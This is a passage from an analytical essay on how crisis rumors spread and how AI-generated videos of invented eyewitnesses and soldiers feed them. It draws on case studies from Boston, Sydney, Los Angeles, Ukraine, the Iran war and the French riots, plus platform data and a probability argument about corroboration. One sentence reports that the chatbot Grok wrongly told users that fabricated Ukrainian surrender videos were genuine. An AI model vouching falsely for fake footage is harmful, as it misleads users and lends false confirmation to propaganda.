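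Shortly before seven in the morning, the FBI and news organizations named the real suspects, and the accusation against Tripathi collapsed within a few hours. Shibutani's theory predicts this, but it is only one case, and corrections were already gaining on the false posts before the announcement. Starbird and colleagues could not trace the rumor's end exactly because of gaps in the data.

### Who corrects, who deletes and who stays silent

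These ratios count every post equally, whether it reaches ten people or a million. In *How Information Snowballs*, Arif, Shanahan and colleagues also measured the potential audience. They studied rumors from December 2014, when a gunman held 18 people hostage in a Sydney café. For each tweet, they recorded how many followers the author had and how many times other users copied it. Follower counts are a rough guide to audience, because not every follower sees a post and people who don't follow the author may see it.

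One rumor was that federal police were raiding homes in Lakemba, a largely Muslim suburb. It may have started when someone saw twenty officers on a prearranged tour of the local mosque. Sky News Australia reported the raids as fact to its 146,000 followers, and others copied the tweet about 137 times. An hour later the Australian Federal Police posted a one-sentence denial. The police account had only 2,569 followers, but users copied the denial about 480 times, and their accounts had a combined 1.9 million followers. Denials rose from three a minute to 62 a minute almost at once, and soon outnumbered posts supporting the rumor.

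A large audience did not guarantee this effect. When a user with 105,000 followers repeated the police denial eleven minutes later, only six copies followed. Arif and colleagues suggest that such a post may still do some good, because someone who reads it may decide not to share the rumor. They could not measure this, since such a decision leaves no trace. Another Sydney rumor, that the radio host Ray Hadley had spoken to a hostage, turned out to be true, so a successful denial would have done harm.

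Denials also overtook a false rumor that a plane from the Canadian airline WestJet had been hijacked. Many of these denials were retweets of a handful of accounts, according to the University of Washington's *The Twittersphere does listen to the voice of reason sometimes* (2016). In this case and in Lakemba, the crowd mainly repeated denials that a few accounts had written. The phrase "self-correcting crowd" suggests a larger role than this. Researchers have continued to examine the idea, for example in *A Closer Look at the Self-Correcting Crowd* (Arif, Robinson and colleagues, 2017).

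Most people who post about a false rumor do not correct it. Security Magazine's *During Disasters, Active Twitter Users Likely to Spread Falsehoods* describes a study of two false rumors from Hurricane Sandy and two from the Boston bombing. Between 86% and 91% of active users spread the false report, and nearly as many did nothing to correct it. The study counted tweets, so these figures leave out people who read a rumor without posting about it.

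Many people who believe a false report may never learn that it was false. In a survey covered by the American Press Institute's *How false information spreads and gets corrected on Twitter*, only 16% of people who used Twitter for news said they had posted something they later found to be false. Among those who had encountered a false tweet, 62% said they learned of the error from a source outside Twitter, and 59% from a tweet pointing it out. Such surveys leave out people who still believe the false report.

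Deleting a post is another way to correct it. Facebook (2014) studied rumors on its own site and found that some users removed a post after learning it was a known rumor, especially a false one. The rumors spread about as far anyway, and people often uploaded the same one again. People who have already read a post also don't learn from its deletion that it was wrong. If the father in the port city deletes the van clip at 10:20, the parents he sent it to at 9:50 may still believe it.

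### Evidence and frames

Corrections in these studies mostly addressed facts, such as whether a girl had died or whether the police had raided a house. Kate Starbird, who led the Boston study, now thinks the facts are only part of the problem. In *Facts, Frames, and (Mis)interpretations* (2025), she presents rumors as a product of collective sensemaking. She builds on Shibutani's view of rumor as a joint explanation and adds an account of how people connect evidence to what they already think.

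In this account, a frame is a set of expectations that gives an observation its meaning. People need frames because a photograph of a man with a backpack does not show who he is or why he is there. Someone who sees the photograph fits it into a frame, then looks for other things the frame leads them to expect. What they find can strengthen or change the frame, and when they post it, other people use it in the same way. Pistorius (2026), in *From online rumors to participatory disinformation*, reports that Starbird returned to the Boston research in a keynote this year and argued that false evidence misleads people, but that they are "also misled through faulty frames".

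The rumor about the two men with backpacks fits this description. The photographs were genuine. People who suspected the government looked for signs of a military connection and found one in the emblem on a cap. The identification later changed from Navy SEALs to private contractors, which supported the same suspicion. The Lakemba rumor may have arisen similarly. Officers really were outside the mosque, and anyone who saw them could easily have assumed a raid because of the hostage crisis across the city.

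Suppose a resident of the port city films two officers hosing down the road at 10:30. People who believe the van hit the crowd will say the police are washing away blood, but the officers may be clearing spilled fuel. A fact-checker could confirm the video's time, place and authenticity and still leave viewers with a false belief. Someone who learns that the van clip was generated may still believe the van hit the crowd, because the video of the hosing now seems to be evidence for it.

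Starbird's *Returning to Rumoring* lists ten conditions that help rumors spread, including uncertainty, distrust of officials and strong emotion. The list also includes compelling evidence, such as first-person accounts, photographs and videos, and the opportunity to take part by adding evidence or an interpretation. It combines earlier theory with cases such as the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when residents posted pictures of oil-covered birds and beaches. It doesn't weight the conditions, so it doesn't show how much a video adds to a rumor's spread when uncertainty and distrust are already high.

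The frame account has a similar limit, because researchers usually identify a frame after they know that a rumor was false, when almost any mistake can be attributed to one. Researchers could test the account better by recording what different groups expect before a piece of evidence appears, then checking whether those expectations predict how each group interprets it. The account does explain why the same photograph can calm one group and enrage another, which counts of posts do not explain.

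Frames can also come from people who want to mislead. Pistorius describes what Starbird calls participatory disinformation, in which public figures, online influencers and ordinary users develop a misleading story together. Some of them may be sincere. A politician can say for weeks that the police are planning violence, and a resident who believes it will then interpret an unclear video as evidence of it, without either of them fabricating anything.

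### What generated video may change

The rumors in these studies depended on evidence that already existed. The people who suspected the government in Boston had to search through real photographs, and the person who added a picture to the story of the dead girl had to find one. This limited what a frame could produce, because a search might turn up nothing or something that contradicted the theory. With a video model, a person who expects to see a van hitting a crowd can make that scene instead of looking for it. The frame then determines the evidence directly, and other users may take the video as independent confirmation.

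Researchers could also generally assume that a witness was a person. Witnesses made mistakes, as someone outside the Lakemba mosque may have done, but a reporter could ask where they had stood and what they had actually seen. Witnesses could also withdraw a statement out of embarrassment or concern for others. When an AI-generated face describes an attack, there is no witness to question, and only the video's maker could withdraw the account. Starbird lists first-person accounts as compelling because they make an event feel tangible, and an invented account may do this equally well.

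People checking pictures have often relied on finding an earlier copy. In *Verifying Two Suspicious “Street Sharks” During Hurricane Sandy*, Tom Phillips, who was running a blog that checked viral images, recalls working with a journalist from The Atlantic to verify shark pictures that appeared during the storm. Five years later, during Hurricane Harvey, a tweet again showed a shark supposedly swimming through floodwater. Starbird opens a lecture in *A Spotlight on Rumors* with this example. A reused image becomes easier to refute because anyone who searches for it can find the earlier version and its date.

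Fact-checkers can still trace miscaptioned footage, the most common kind among the videos that X users challenged, by searching for an earlier version. But a newly generated clip may not have one, so a search that finds nothing doesn't show whether the clip is generated or a genuine recording that a resident made two minutes ago. Searching is therefore least useful for new videos from the scene, which are also the ones people most want to see during a crisis.

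## Invented eyewitnesses and insiders

The van clip leaves viewers to work out who was driving and whether the driver meant to hit anyone, but an invented speaker can tell them. Suppose two more videos appear in the port city at 10:40, and an AI model generated both the speakers and their words. In one, a woman with a cut forehead stands near the pharmacy and says the van sped up when the driver saw people in the road. In the other, a young man in a police uniform whispers from a parked car that officers had orders to clear the street, whatever the consequences.

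The woman is a synthetic eyewitness, an AI-generated person who claims to be at the scene. The officer is a synthetic insider, an AI-generated person, such as a soldier, nurse or official, who claims knowledge from inside an organization. One character can be both, like a soldier who appears to film himself at a riot.

### How they differ from other fakes and sources

The van clip has no speaker, so it belongs in neither category. Residents can check it by comparing it with the real street and looking for damage where the van supposedly hit people. They can't check the officer's claim this way, because nothing in the street will show whether the police received an order.

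When a deepfake imitates someone viewers recognize, such as the chief of police, that person can go on camera and deny having made the statement. An invented officer has no real counterpart to come forward, so the police would have to show that nobody on their staff made it. Both kinds of video can use a real person's face. Some of the invented Ukrainian soldiers described below have the faces of Russian streamers, but they are synthetic insiders because the clips present them as unknown conscripts.

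Real anonymous sources also hide their names from the public, but usually not from the reporter. A reporter who quotes an unnamed officer has normally confirmed that the officer works for the police, and can ask them more questions later.

### What a speaker adds to a picture

A speaker first adds a claim of firsthand knowledge to a rumor by implying "I was there" or "I work there". Sometimes the caption makes this claim too. Full Fact's *Cost of living protest video is AI generated* examines a video of an invented protester, whom the caption called "just a real man from the crowd".

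A photograph of a tired soldier can be interpreted in many ways, but a soldier who speaks in a video can tell viewers what the scene means and what to do about it. StopFake, a site that examines fabrications about Ukraine, describes generated soldiers who complain of having to pay for hospital treatment and urge people to hide from recruiters because, they say, peace is six months away.

Finally, the speaker seems to be taking a risk. The whispering officer could apparently lose his job, and a rioter who admits being paid is confessing to something shameful. People reasonably trust a statement more when it could hurt the person making it, because few people would take that risk for a lie. An invented speaker takes no such risk, and the person who made the video may be anonymous.

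### "Bob" and the paid rioter in Los Angeles

In June 2025, people in Los Angeles protested against immigration raids, and President Trump sent in the National Guard and the Marines. On June 9, the TikTok account @maybenotquitereal posted a video of a Guardsman named Bob filming himself on duty. Bob offered viewers a look at how the troops were preparing for "today's gassing" of protesters. In a follow-up, he said the crowd was throwing balloons full of oil.

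The video had more than 960,000 views by Tuesday afternoon, according to *Social media algorithms boost L.A. protest misinformation in 'combustible' environment* (Lyngaas and Stelter, 2025). It carried no AI label, as The Hill's *Misinformation rages as protests roil Los Angeles* notes. The BBC Verify live page (Irvine-Brown, Gilder and colleagues, 2025) used a fake TikTok video of Guard troops in Los Angeles to show readers what visual mistakes to look for, including a police car marked "LAPC" instead of "LAPD".

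On June 11, the National Guard published its own rebuttal, *Guard Identifies AI-Generated Fake Videos* (2025), which is a few sentences long. It calls the videos fake and points out that the name tape reads "Bob", the rank reads "E-6", and gibberish appears where "U.S. Army" should be. In one video, Bob eats a burrito through a mask. The first clip seems to have been gone from TikTok by the time the rebuttal appeared. The Guard relied entirely on visible flaws, most of which a better model could avoid. "E-6" is a different kind of mistake, because it is a pay grade and a real sergeant would wear a rank.

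Dodds's *Fake videos and AI chatbots drive disinformation about LA protests* describes a clip on X in which an influencer in a suspiciously clean T-shirt asks a masked man why he is rioting. The man replies that he was paid to be there and just wants to destroy things. Dodds gives no view count for the clip.

The clip supported a much older rumor. *Misinformation swirls amid LA unrest* (Atkinson, 2025) reports that claims about paid protesters often surface during civil unrest. In Los Angeles, people had also taken a prank Craigslist advertisement for paid rioters as proof. The clip added someone who admitted taking money. A month later, a similar clip appeared in the Philippines, in which a generated protester told a generated reporter that he had come for the incentives. *FACT-CHECK* (PressOnePH, 2025) identified that clip by the watermark of Veo, Google's video model. Both clips built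 on a rumor people already told, as Shibutani would have expected of successful propaganda, and a paid protester's confession can be reused at almost any protest.

### Ukrainian soldiers who surrender and weep

In November 2025, Russian forces were closing in on Pokrovsk, a city in eastern Ukraine they had been trying to capture for more than a year. Dozens of generated videos showed Ukrainian soldiers laying down their weapons there or crying on their way to the front. The videos drew millions of views, according to AFP's *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war*.

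A post on X on November 5 used several clips that appeared to show Ukrainian soldiers surrendering to claim that thousands were giving themselves up. Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, found the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, on the clips and reported that Ukraine denied any mass surrender. Other clips showed hands with too many fingers, a floating stretcher, and a man walking easily with his leg in a cast. Myth Detector's *How Sora-Generated Videos Are Used to Discredit Ukrainian Soldiers* reports that President Zelensky himself called the situation in Pokrovsk "very difficult", so the rumor had some truth behind it. Myth Detector also checked a post that mixed generated video with real, older photographs of captured soldiers. A viewer who confirmed the photographs were real might have trusted the rest.

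The best-known speaker was a sobbing man in a helmet who said he was 23, had been mobilized, and was being taken to the town of Chasiv Yar. DW's *Fact check* (2025) found the clip in a dozen languages, with at least 1.8 million views on one Hungarian X account. The helmet did not match Ukrainian equipment, and a face search led to a streamer from St. Petersburg. The script was also wrong, since Ukraine's minimum conscription age is 25, and a fact-checker can use that error however realistic the video looks.

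DW traced the clip to a TikTok account, @fantomoko, which had posted dozens of videos of crying soldiers. Some of the soldiers had the face of Aleksei Gubanov, a critic of Vladimir Putin who lives in New York and told DW he had nothing to do with the videos. Most of the clips had only a few thousand views, but the top four had more than 5.2 million in total. TikTok deleted the accounts that appeared to be behind the videos. By then other people had copied the clips to Facebook, Telegram and Instagram, and AFP also found them in a Serbian tabloid and on the website of a Russian weekly.

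### Crying American soldiers during the Iran war

On April 4, 2026, an X account shared a video of a woman in a US uniform crying in front of smoke and a stalled vehicle. In *Does this video show a US soldier crying*, Tuquero (2026) reports that one post of the video gained 4.4 million views. The stars on the woman's flag patches changed shape and number, and moles appeared and disappeared on her neck.

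The caption quoted her as saying that she had not chosen this war and wanted peace. In the milder lines Tuquero quotes from the clip itself, she says she misses her family every day but is "still here, serving my country". If those lines are representative, whoever wrote the caption turned a homesick soldier into an opponent of the war without altering the video. The volunteers in Allport and Postman's retelling experiments changed stories in much the same way.

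Tuquero (2026), in *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated*, found at least 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly posted videos of invented service members. Together the accounts had more than 174,000 followers and 29.6 million views. Many of the speakers addressed their parents or partners. One, in a video dated April 12, told her father it was almost Christmas. Some of the videos were labeled as AI-generated, but even on those, commenters seemed to think the soldiers were real. The accounts became unavailable after Tuquero asked the platforms about them.

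### Why people make them

Money is the clearest motive in the American case. The woman who thought it was almost Christmas also asked her father to tap the follow button on her account. Another character promoted a shop link while crying. A Facebook page called "Brave Marine" linked to a site of maritime job listings, and the phone number registered to that site had previously been linked to fraud. Still, many of the accounts did not appear to seek money, and Facebook told Tuquero that the pages it removed were not earning any through its own programs. Some makers may have simply wanted an audience, or planned to sell to it later.

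The motives in Los Angeles were mixed. Lyngaas and Stelter describe an apparent bid for "clicks, clout and chaos". The name @maybenotquitereal suggests that whoever invented Bob was at least partly joking. Most of the fakes Dodds saw were aimed at conservatives, but at least one account catered to progressives, as one would expect from people seeking views from any audience.

The Ukrainian clips look more like propaganda, though the evidence for who made them is circumstantial. Analysts quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *AI soldiers* (2025) attribute the campaign to the Kremlin, but the article describes the apparent source as an anonymous account with only a nickname. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation saw signs of a coordinated network aimed at foreign audiences, according to UNN's *A wave of fake AI videos about Ukrainian soldiers 'surrendering'*. The center is part of a government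 at war with Russia, so it has both expertise and a reason to blame Moscow. Moscow's benefit from the clips doesn't prove that it ordered them, and one person chasing views could have posted dozens of videos of crying soldiers.

There is better evidence on how the clips spread. *Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the detection company Sensity found more than 1,000 similar videos. New or anonymous accounts typically posted them on TikTok or Telegram. Videos that attracted attention moved to larger platforms, and then pro-Russian bloggers and websites picked up the story. Sensity's founder argues that with thousands of videos aimed at small audiences, no single clip has to go viral. The figures for @fantomoko don't fit this well, since a few hits brought in nearly all of its views. For that account, making many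 clips seems to have worked more by raising the odds of a hit.

Some people generate videos to support a specific military claim. United24 Media's *Russia turns to AI-made victory videos as battlefield gains in Ukraine stall* describes a video in which Ukrainian soldiers supposedly surrender and raise a Russian flag in the village of Pyskunivka. Ukraine's disinformation center concluded that the soldiers' statement was AI-generated. The invented insiders served as evidence that Russia had taken the village. Individuals may also do this on their own. ISW's *Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine* (2026) describes a Russian military blogger who repeatedly posted AI-altered footage of one brigade, probably to make up for its lack of real advances.

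### Why corroboration fails

People trust an account more when several witnesses agree on it, and usually they should, because separate people rarely invent the same lie. This reasoning holds only if the witnesses are independent.

Suppose that, before any witness speaks, there is a 10% chance that the police drove a van into the crowd. Then three clips appear, each showing a different person who says it happened. Each clip is five times likelier to appear if the event happened than if it did not. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and each independent clip multiplies the odds by five:

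- After one clip the odds are 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%.
- After two they are 25 to 9, about 74%.
- After three they are 125 to 9, about 93%.

Suppose one person made all three clips. Someone who can generate one witness can generate three almost as easily, whether or not a van hit anyone, so the second and third clips add very little evidence. Together, the three might be only 1.5 times as likely to appear if the event happened as if it didn't, perhaps because real violence prompts more people to make clips about it. The odds that it happened are then 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14%.

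A viewer usually doesn't know whether three clips are independent or come from a single maker. How much the suspicion of a single maker matters depends on how often all three clips would appear in each case. The rates below are invented, but they keep the ratios used above. If each independent clip appears 50% of the time when the event happened and 10% of the time when it didn't, all three appear 12.5% and 0.1% of the time, respectively. We assume that a single maker produces all three 15% of the time when the event happened and 10% of the time when it didn't.

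| Viewer's initial suspicion that one person made all three | Probability that the event happened |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 23% |
| Certain | 14% |

Even a 10% suspicion that one person made all the clips removes more than a third of the viewer's confidence. If the event did not happen, three independent people would tell the same false story only once in a thousand times, so a single maker is a far more likely explanation for the clips.

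In the real cases, it was hard to notice that different witnesses came from the same source. @fantomoko used several faces, and viewers naturally take a different face for a different witness. In August 2026 the 23-year-old conscript returned to X in a video that also showed a second crying soldier, so the two appeared to confirm each other's accounts. A detection tool rated both as very likely AI-generated, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026). Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) describes a series of invented British veterans standing in heavy rain, with drops on their foreheads that stayed still while their faces moved. At least two of the clips it shows came from the same TikTok account.

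Copies of the videos on other accounts make the source even harder to identify. Tuquero recommends checking whether an account keeps posting videos of different people who say the same things. This works on the original account, but someone who sees one soldier on Facebook and another on X sees two posts that seem unrelated. A chatbot can then seem to confirm the videos independently. Myth Detector reports that Grok, the chatbot built into X, wrongly told users in several languages that the Ukrainian videos were not AI-generated.

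### Borderline cases

An avatar may read out a real witness's words. Something close to this happened in July 2025, during a rumor that workers were installing incinerators at an immigration detention center in Florida. Michigan Public's *This TikTok video is fake, but every word was taken* (2025) describes a realistic but artificial TikToker whose words all came from a real creator. The rumor had no evidence behind it, and the copy made one person's claim look like two people's. If the original speaker had been at the scene, the avatar's statement could be entirely true. The avatar would still be a synthetic eyewitness if the post presented it as someone who was there, rather than as a narrator openly reading a named witness's statement. It should also not make viewers more confident in the claim, because it repeats evidence they may already have counted.

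The same video can be satire in one post and deception in another. In July 2025 an Instagram account posted videos of invented service members who verbally attacked Trump's supporters and said they had sworn to defend the Constitution. The account's profile said it made AI satire, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025). The soldiers are characters in a sketch when viewers can see that disclosure, but they become synthetic insiders when someone downloads the clip and reposts it as real. The terms therefore have to describe the whole post, including its caption and labels, and not just the video file. Posts that are disclosed as satire but still deceive much of their audience remain hard to classify. A disclosure on a profile page is easy to miss, and Dodds found that many viewers missed the parody labels on the Los Angeles clips.

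The hardest case is a real insider who uses AI to hide their face. Suppose a nurse in the port city knows that the hospital admitted six people with crush injuries. She fears losing her job, so she records a statement and replaces her face and voice with generated ones. Viewers can't tell her from an invented nurse, and software that detects AI would flag both, because it can establish that a face is artificial but not whether a real nurse is speaking. She has no good way to prove that she is real unless someone such as a reporter meets her, confirms where she works and publishes the statement with an explanation of the disguise.

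Face-swapping alone doesn't establish whether the person speaking is a real witness. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien describe a video that used it to show Ukrainian soldiers saying they had heard nothing from their commanders. A real person may have performed on camera, but that person was not necessarily a soldier.

### Do viewers discount anonymous speakers anyway?

The comments on "Bob" partly support the objection that such videos matter little because sensible people already give little weight to a stranger on TikTok. Lyngaas and Stelter report that many commenters called the video a fake, while others appeared to believe it. TIME's *AI Is Spreading—and Countering—L.A. Protest Misinformation* (2025) emphasizes the believers, reporting that thousands of people thanked Bob for his service. Neither report counts the two groups. Comments are also poor evidence of belief, since most viewers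 don't write any and some of the thanks may have been jokes or automated posts. Experiments that measure what people believe after watching a clip provide better evidence.

Even if viewers discount each speaker, they may not discount enough. A skeptical viewer might judge each of the three port city clips to be only twice as likely to appear if the event happened than if it didn't, instead of five times. Her caution about each speaker is reasonable, but if she treats the three clips as independent when they come from one source, her odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47%.

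Contrary to the objection, the speakers are also not entirely anonymous. Bob had no surname, but he wore a Guard uniform, and viewers who thanked him were responding to the Guard's reputation. The crying conscript seemed familiar as an ordinary person. Ian Garner, a specialist in Russian propaganda, told AFP that such clips work by presenting "somebody just like you", who could be a viewer's brother or father.

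For some viewers that resemblance is almost literal. Task & Purpose's *Military families face waves of AI videos meant to sow discord* reports that videos of invented soldiers grieving for dead friends were reaching the families of deployed US troops. By mid-April 2026 the Iran war had killed thirteen American service members. Shannon Razsadin, who runs an organization for military families, told Tuquero that the videos heightened anxiety in families already facing many unknowns. A father who barely believes one of these videos may still spend the evening trying to reach his daughter's unit.

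## Whether generated video increases the volume of rumor

Millions of people saw the invented soldiers, but view counts alone don't show that generated video increases the volume of rumor. Without the clips, the same people might have watched old footage with a false caption, or repeated the same claims in words.

The answer also depends on whether one counts distinct rumors or posts and views, since a single rumor can produce many posts and views. Early in the Iran war of 2026, an AI-generated video appeared to show missiles striking Tel Aviv. TechBriefly (2026), summarizing an analysis by the BBC's verification team, reports that the clip featured in more than 300 posts and drew tens of millions of views.

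### Counting false stories

Fact-checkers provide the nearest thing to a count of distinct rumors. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) publishes a monthly tally of articles by fact-checking organizations across Europe. For October 2025, EDMO (2025) found that 210 of 1,722 articles, or 12%, dealt with AI-generated content. In a brief from January, EDMO (2026) put the figure at 252 of 1,605, or 16%. Each figure was a record at the time, and both include images as well as video.

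Between the two briefs, articles about AI content rose by 42 while articles about everything else fell by 159. This would fit generated content replacing other false stories instead of adding to them, but the tally is better evidence of what fact-checkers spend their time on than of how many rumors exist. Fact-checkers can write only so many articles in a month, so their total might have stayed level even if the number of false stories had doubled. Several organizations may also check the same story.

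### Generated clips among noted posts

To build the CONVEX dataset, Chrysidis and colleagues collected about 1.8 million Community Notes on misleading posts, written between January 2021 and January 2026. They kept the notes that mentioned an image or video and downloaded the posts that were still accessible. The video part of the dataset has 86,131 entries, each pairing one note with one post, so a post with two notes can appear twice. Generated videos account for 12.8% of the entries, but their share of distinct posts may be nearer 15% because they received fewer notes each (1.61 on average, compared with 1.85 for miscaptioned videos).

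Notes on generated video increased, with sharp rises after OpenAI released Sora 2 and Google released Veo 3.1 in the autumn of 2025. The timing suggests that better tools led people to post more generated clips, but users who had just read about Sora may also have been quicker to suspect a clip and write a note. Miscaptioned footage remained the largest category throughout. The data end before the Iran war and before the release of most of the cheap models now on sale.

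Chrysidis and colleagues also examined whether generated clips are unusually popular. They called a post viral if its retweets, likes and replies together put it in the top 1% for the month. They then calculated a "virality share" for each category:

virality share = category's share of viral posts ÷ category's share of all noted posts

A value of 1 means that a category is as common among viral posts as among the rest. Generated video averaged 1.25, so it was a quarter more common among viral posts than its overall numbers would suggest. Multiplying each category's share of the noted videos by its virality share gives a rough breakdown of the viral ones:

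| Type of video | Share of noted videos | Virality share | Implied share of viral videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 75.6% | 0.97 | 73% |
| AI-generated | 12.8% | 1.25 | 16% |
| Edited | 9.3% | 1.13 | 11% |

The last column is approximate because the virality shares are averages of monthly values. Even so, between four and five miscaptioned clips went viral for every generated clip that did.

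Generated videos also drew a different kind of engagement from miscaptioned ones. Chrysidis and colleagues scored each post's retweets, replies and likes against the average for the month, on a logarithmic scale. They then added the scores for retweets and replies and subtracted twice the score for likes. Generated videos scored lower than miscaptioned ones, and the researchers concluded that generated content spreads mainly through "passive engagement". This matters for rumor because retweeting a clip passes it on, while liking it may not. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean few retweets, because additional likes also lower the score.

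### Less believable but more popular

An earlier study suggests that AI-generated misleading posts receive more reposts, as well as more likes, than other misleading posts. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, analyzed 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025. On average, the AI-generated posts received 48% more likes and 17% more reposts than the others, and X displayed them 40% more often.

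Some of that difference came from who posted them and what they were about. After adjusting for features such as topic, type of media and number of followers, Drolsbach and colleagues still found 19% more likes, 16% more reposts and 12% more displays. The study was observational, so an unmeasured factor, such as how striking the pictures were, could explain the remaining gap.

Drolsbach and colleagues found AI-generated content in 7.33% of the posts they studied, compared with 12.8% in CONVEX. The difference alone doesn't show growth, because they also counted text, images and audio, and used only posts with a note that raters had found helpful. Their figures for video are more comparable. About 2,000 of the AI-generated posts contained a video, as did about 20,100 of the others, so AI-generated posts made up roughly 9% of those with video. The remaining gap between 9% and 12.8% is consistent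 with growth, though the two samples still differ in how they selected posts.

The AI-generated posts were also less believable. Drolsbach and colleagues had a language model rate how plausible each post would seem to a general audience, and it gave 77% of the AI-generated posts the lowest rating, compared with 62% of the others. Human coders who compared pairs of posts mostly agreed with the model's ratings. However, the researchers had told the model that every post was misleading, so its ratings are weak evidence of how many users were fooled.

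Earlier research found that people are more likely to share rumors they believe, so it is surprising that less believable posts spread further. One likely reason is that many of these posts were not really rumors. Almost 19% of the AI-generated posts were about entertainment, compared with 10% of the others, and someone who shares an absurd picture for fun isn't trying to find out what happened. An average across everything on X may therefore be a poor guide to how far a realistic clip of a police van spreads on the night of a riot.

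### Certainty and sharing

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on sharing with family and friends, fits the earlier research better. In it, 973 American adults watched 18 silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them generated. For each video, participants decided whether AI had made it, rated their certainty from 0 to 100%, and said how likely they would be to share it in a private chat.

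Participants were right 62.5% of the time and, on average, 63.7% certain. These figures are close because overconfidence and underconfidence canceled out, not because participants judged their own accuracy well. The least accurate participants, about a quarter of the total, were right 45% of the time and 62% certain. The most accurate were right 82% of the time and only 67% certain.

Xue and colleagues measured excess certainty by subtracting the result of each judgment (1 if right, 0 if wrong) from the participant's certainty. Someone who is 90% certain scores 0.9 if wrong and −0.1 if right. Participants with higher average scores were more willing to share overall. They were more willing to share videos they thought were real, but less willing to share videos they thought were generated.

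These results suggest that a father who is wrongly certain that the van clip is real would be especially likely to send it to other parents. A realistic clip could then increase the number of posts by making more people wrongly certain that it is real. But the study found only a correlation, and asking people where a video came from may have changed what they wanted to share. The videos also covered subjects such as cooking and melting glaciers, which gave viewers no reason to worry about a child.

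### The Iran war

The United States and Israel began their military campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. BBC Verify found numerous generated videos and fabricated satellite images of the war, with hundreds of millions of views in total. Copeland's *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech* describes one clip that showed Dubai's Burj Khalifa in flames and people running towards it. The clip had tens of millions of views. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that by March 4, the BBC's Shayan Sardarizadeh thought the war might already have set a record for viral AI-generated visuals.

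Some people who posted these clips earned money from them. X and other platforms share revenue with users, and Brookings notes that X's payments depend on how many impressions a user's posts receive. (X soon threatened to suspend payments to accounts that posted undisclosed AI footage of the war.) A creator paid this way may earn as much from another clip of missiles over Tel Aviv as from a new claim, so payments could increase posts and views while adding few distinct rumors.

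Governments were another source. Tuquero (2026) reports that Iran released AI-generated imagery through state-affiliated channels and used fake accounts to spread favorable messages. Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* reports that one coordinated campaign drew more than 145 million views in under two weeks. Cyabra sells services for detecting such campaigns, and its total covers the whole campaign, not just generated video.

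Old footage presented as new circulated at the same time and made up much of the misinformation. According to Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact identified at least 20 widely shared misleading images and videos and warned that these were only a fraction of the total.

These figures don't show what share of the rumors about the war involved generated video, because none comes with a total for all misleading footage or for rumors spread in words. Researchers quoted in Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026) thought that the volume of AI visuals far exceeded anything in previous conflicts. They are probably right, but realistic video was harder to generate during earlier wars, so more AI visuals would be expected even if the total amount of rumor had not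 changed.

### The French riots

In October 2026, protests in France over living costs and public services turned into some of the country's worst riots in decades. Lee and Summers, in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, examined three videos that people were sharing as scenes from the unrest:

- A generated video showed "illegal migrants" hanging Palestinian and Jordanian flags on the Eiffel Tower. It gained more than six million views on X.
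- A genuine video of looters in a sports store came from Los Angeles and dated from November 2023.
- A genuine video supposedly showed people selling looted goods on the street. It showed street vendors in Madrid, and someone had posted it five days before the protests escalated into widespread riots.

The story these videos supported was older than the riots. EDMO's *AFTER CEUTA, DISINFORMATION FUELS RACISM AND RELIGIOUS INTOLERANCE* (2026) describes how American and European far-right commentators had already presented September's student protests as proof that immigration was destroying France. In October, people illustrated this claim with both generated videos and old ones.

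The Straits Times' *Covert Russian network exploited French riots on social media, EU report says* (2026) describes an internal EU assessment of a Russian network that exploited the unrest by posting videos imitating Western news outlets. Some of the videos falsely claimed that migrants had raped protesters. The assessment found no evidence that Moscow or anyone else had started or escalated the protests.

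According to the French foreign ministry, the ten most-viewed X posts about the unrest from MAGA-linked accounts drew more than 49 million views from October 16 to 18. The top ten from Israeli officials, media and influencers drew more than 35 million, and the top ten from pro-Russian accounts drew 2.8 million. These figures measure the reach of hostile commentary, whatever footage it used, so they don't show how many of those views were due to generated video.

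Alliance4Europe's *EU Unrest Report* (2026) offers more systematic monitoring, covering October 11 to November 6. According to its preface, a pro-Russian operation known as Matryoshka circulated ten false stories under the names of ten media outlets on October 19 alone. This figure counts distinct stories, but from only one producer. A story becomes a rumor when other people pass it on, so the figure doesn't measure how many rumors Matryoshka started, if any.

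### The argument that generation adds little

Some researchers expected generative AI to have little effect on how much misinformation people see. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), three of them argue as follows:

1. False material was already cheap and plentiful. Anyone could invent a story, reuse an old picture or edit one in Photoshop, and most of the results went unnoticed. Making more of something that is not scarce changes little.
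2. Attention is limited. A false video affects nobody until someone sees it, and people can't watch more just because more exists. Only so many posts can go viral.
3. Demand determines how much misinformation people consume. A small, very active group accounts for most of it, and what distinguishes its members is strong partisanship or distrust of institutions, since everyone has access to the same material. They also care less about the details of a story than about the broad narrative it supports, so existing material satisfies them easily.

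If all three are true, generated video should mostly replace other false material without increasing the total. Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubt that greater realism would make much difference, because people who wanted more convincing fakes could already make them. They estimate that misleading content is so rare compared with reliable news that AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content before the gain to misleading content outweighed the gain to reliable news. Simon and Altay defended the same position in a later article, *Generative AI and elections*.

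The French videos fit this argument well. People who wanted to show looters in France used video of a store in Los Angeles, and miscaptioned footage still dominates CONVEX five years after its first notes. The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive news media, and that the effects could be larger elsewhere.

### Footage made to order

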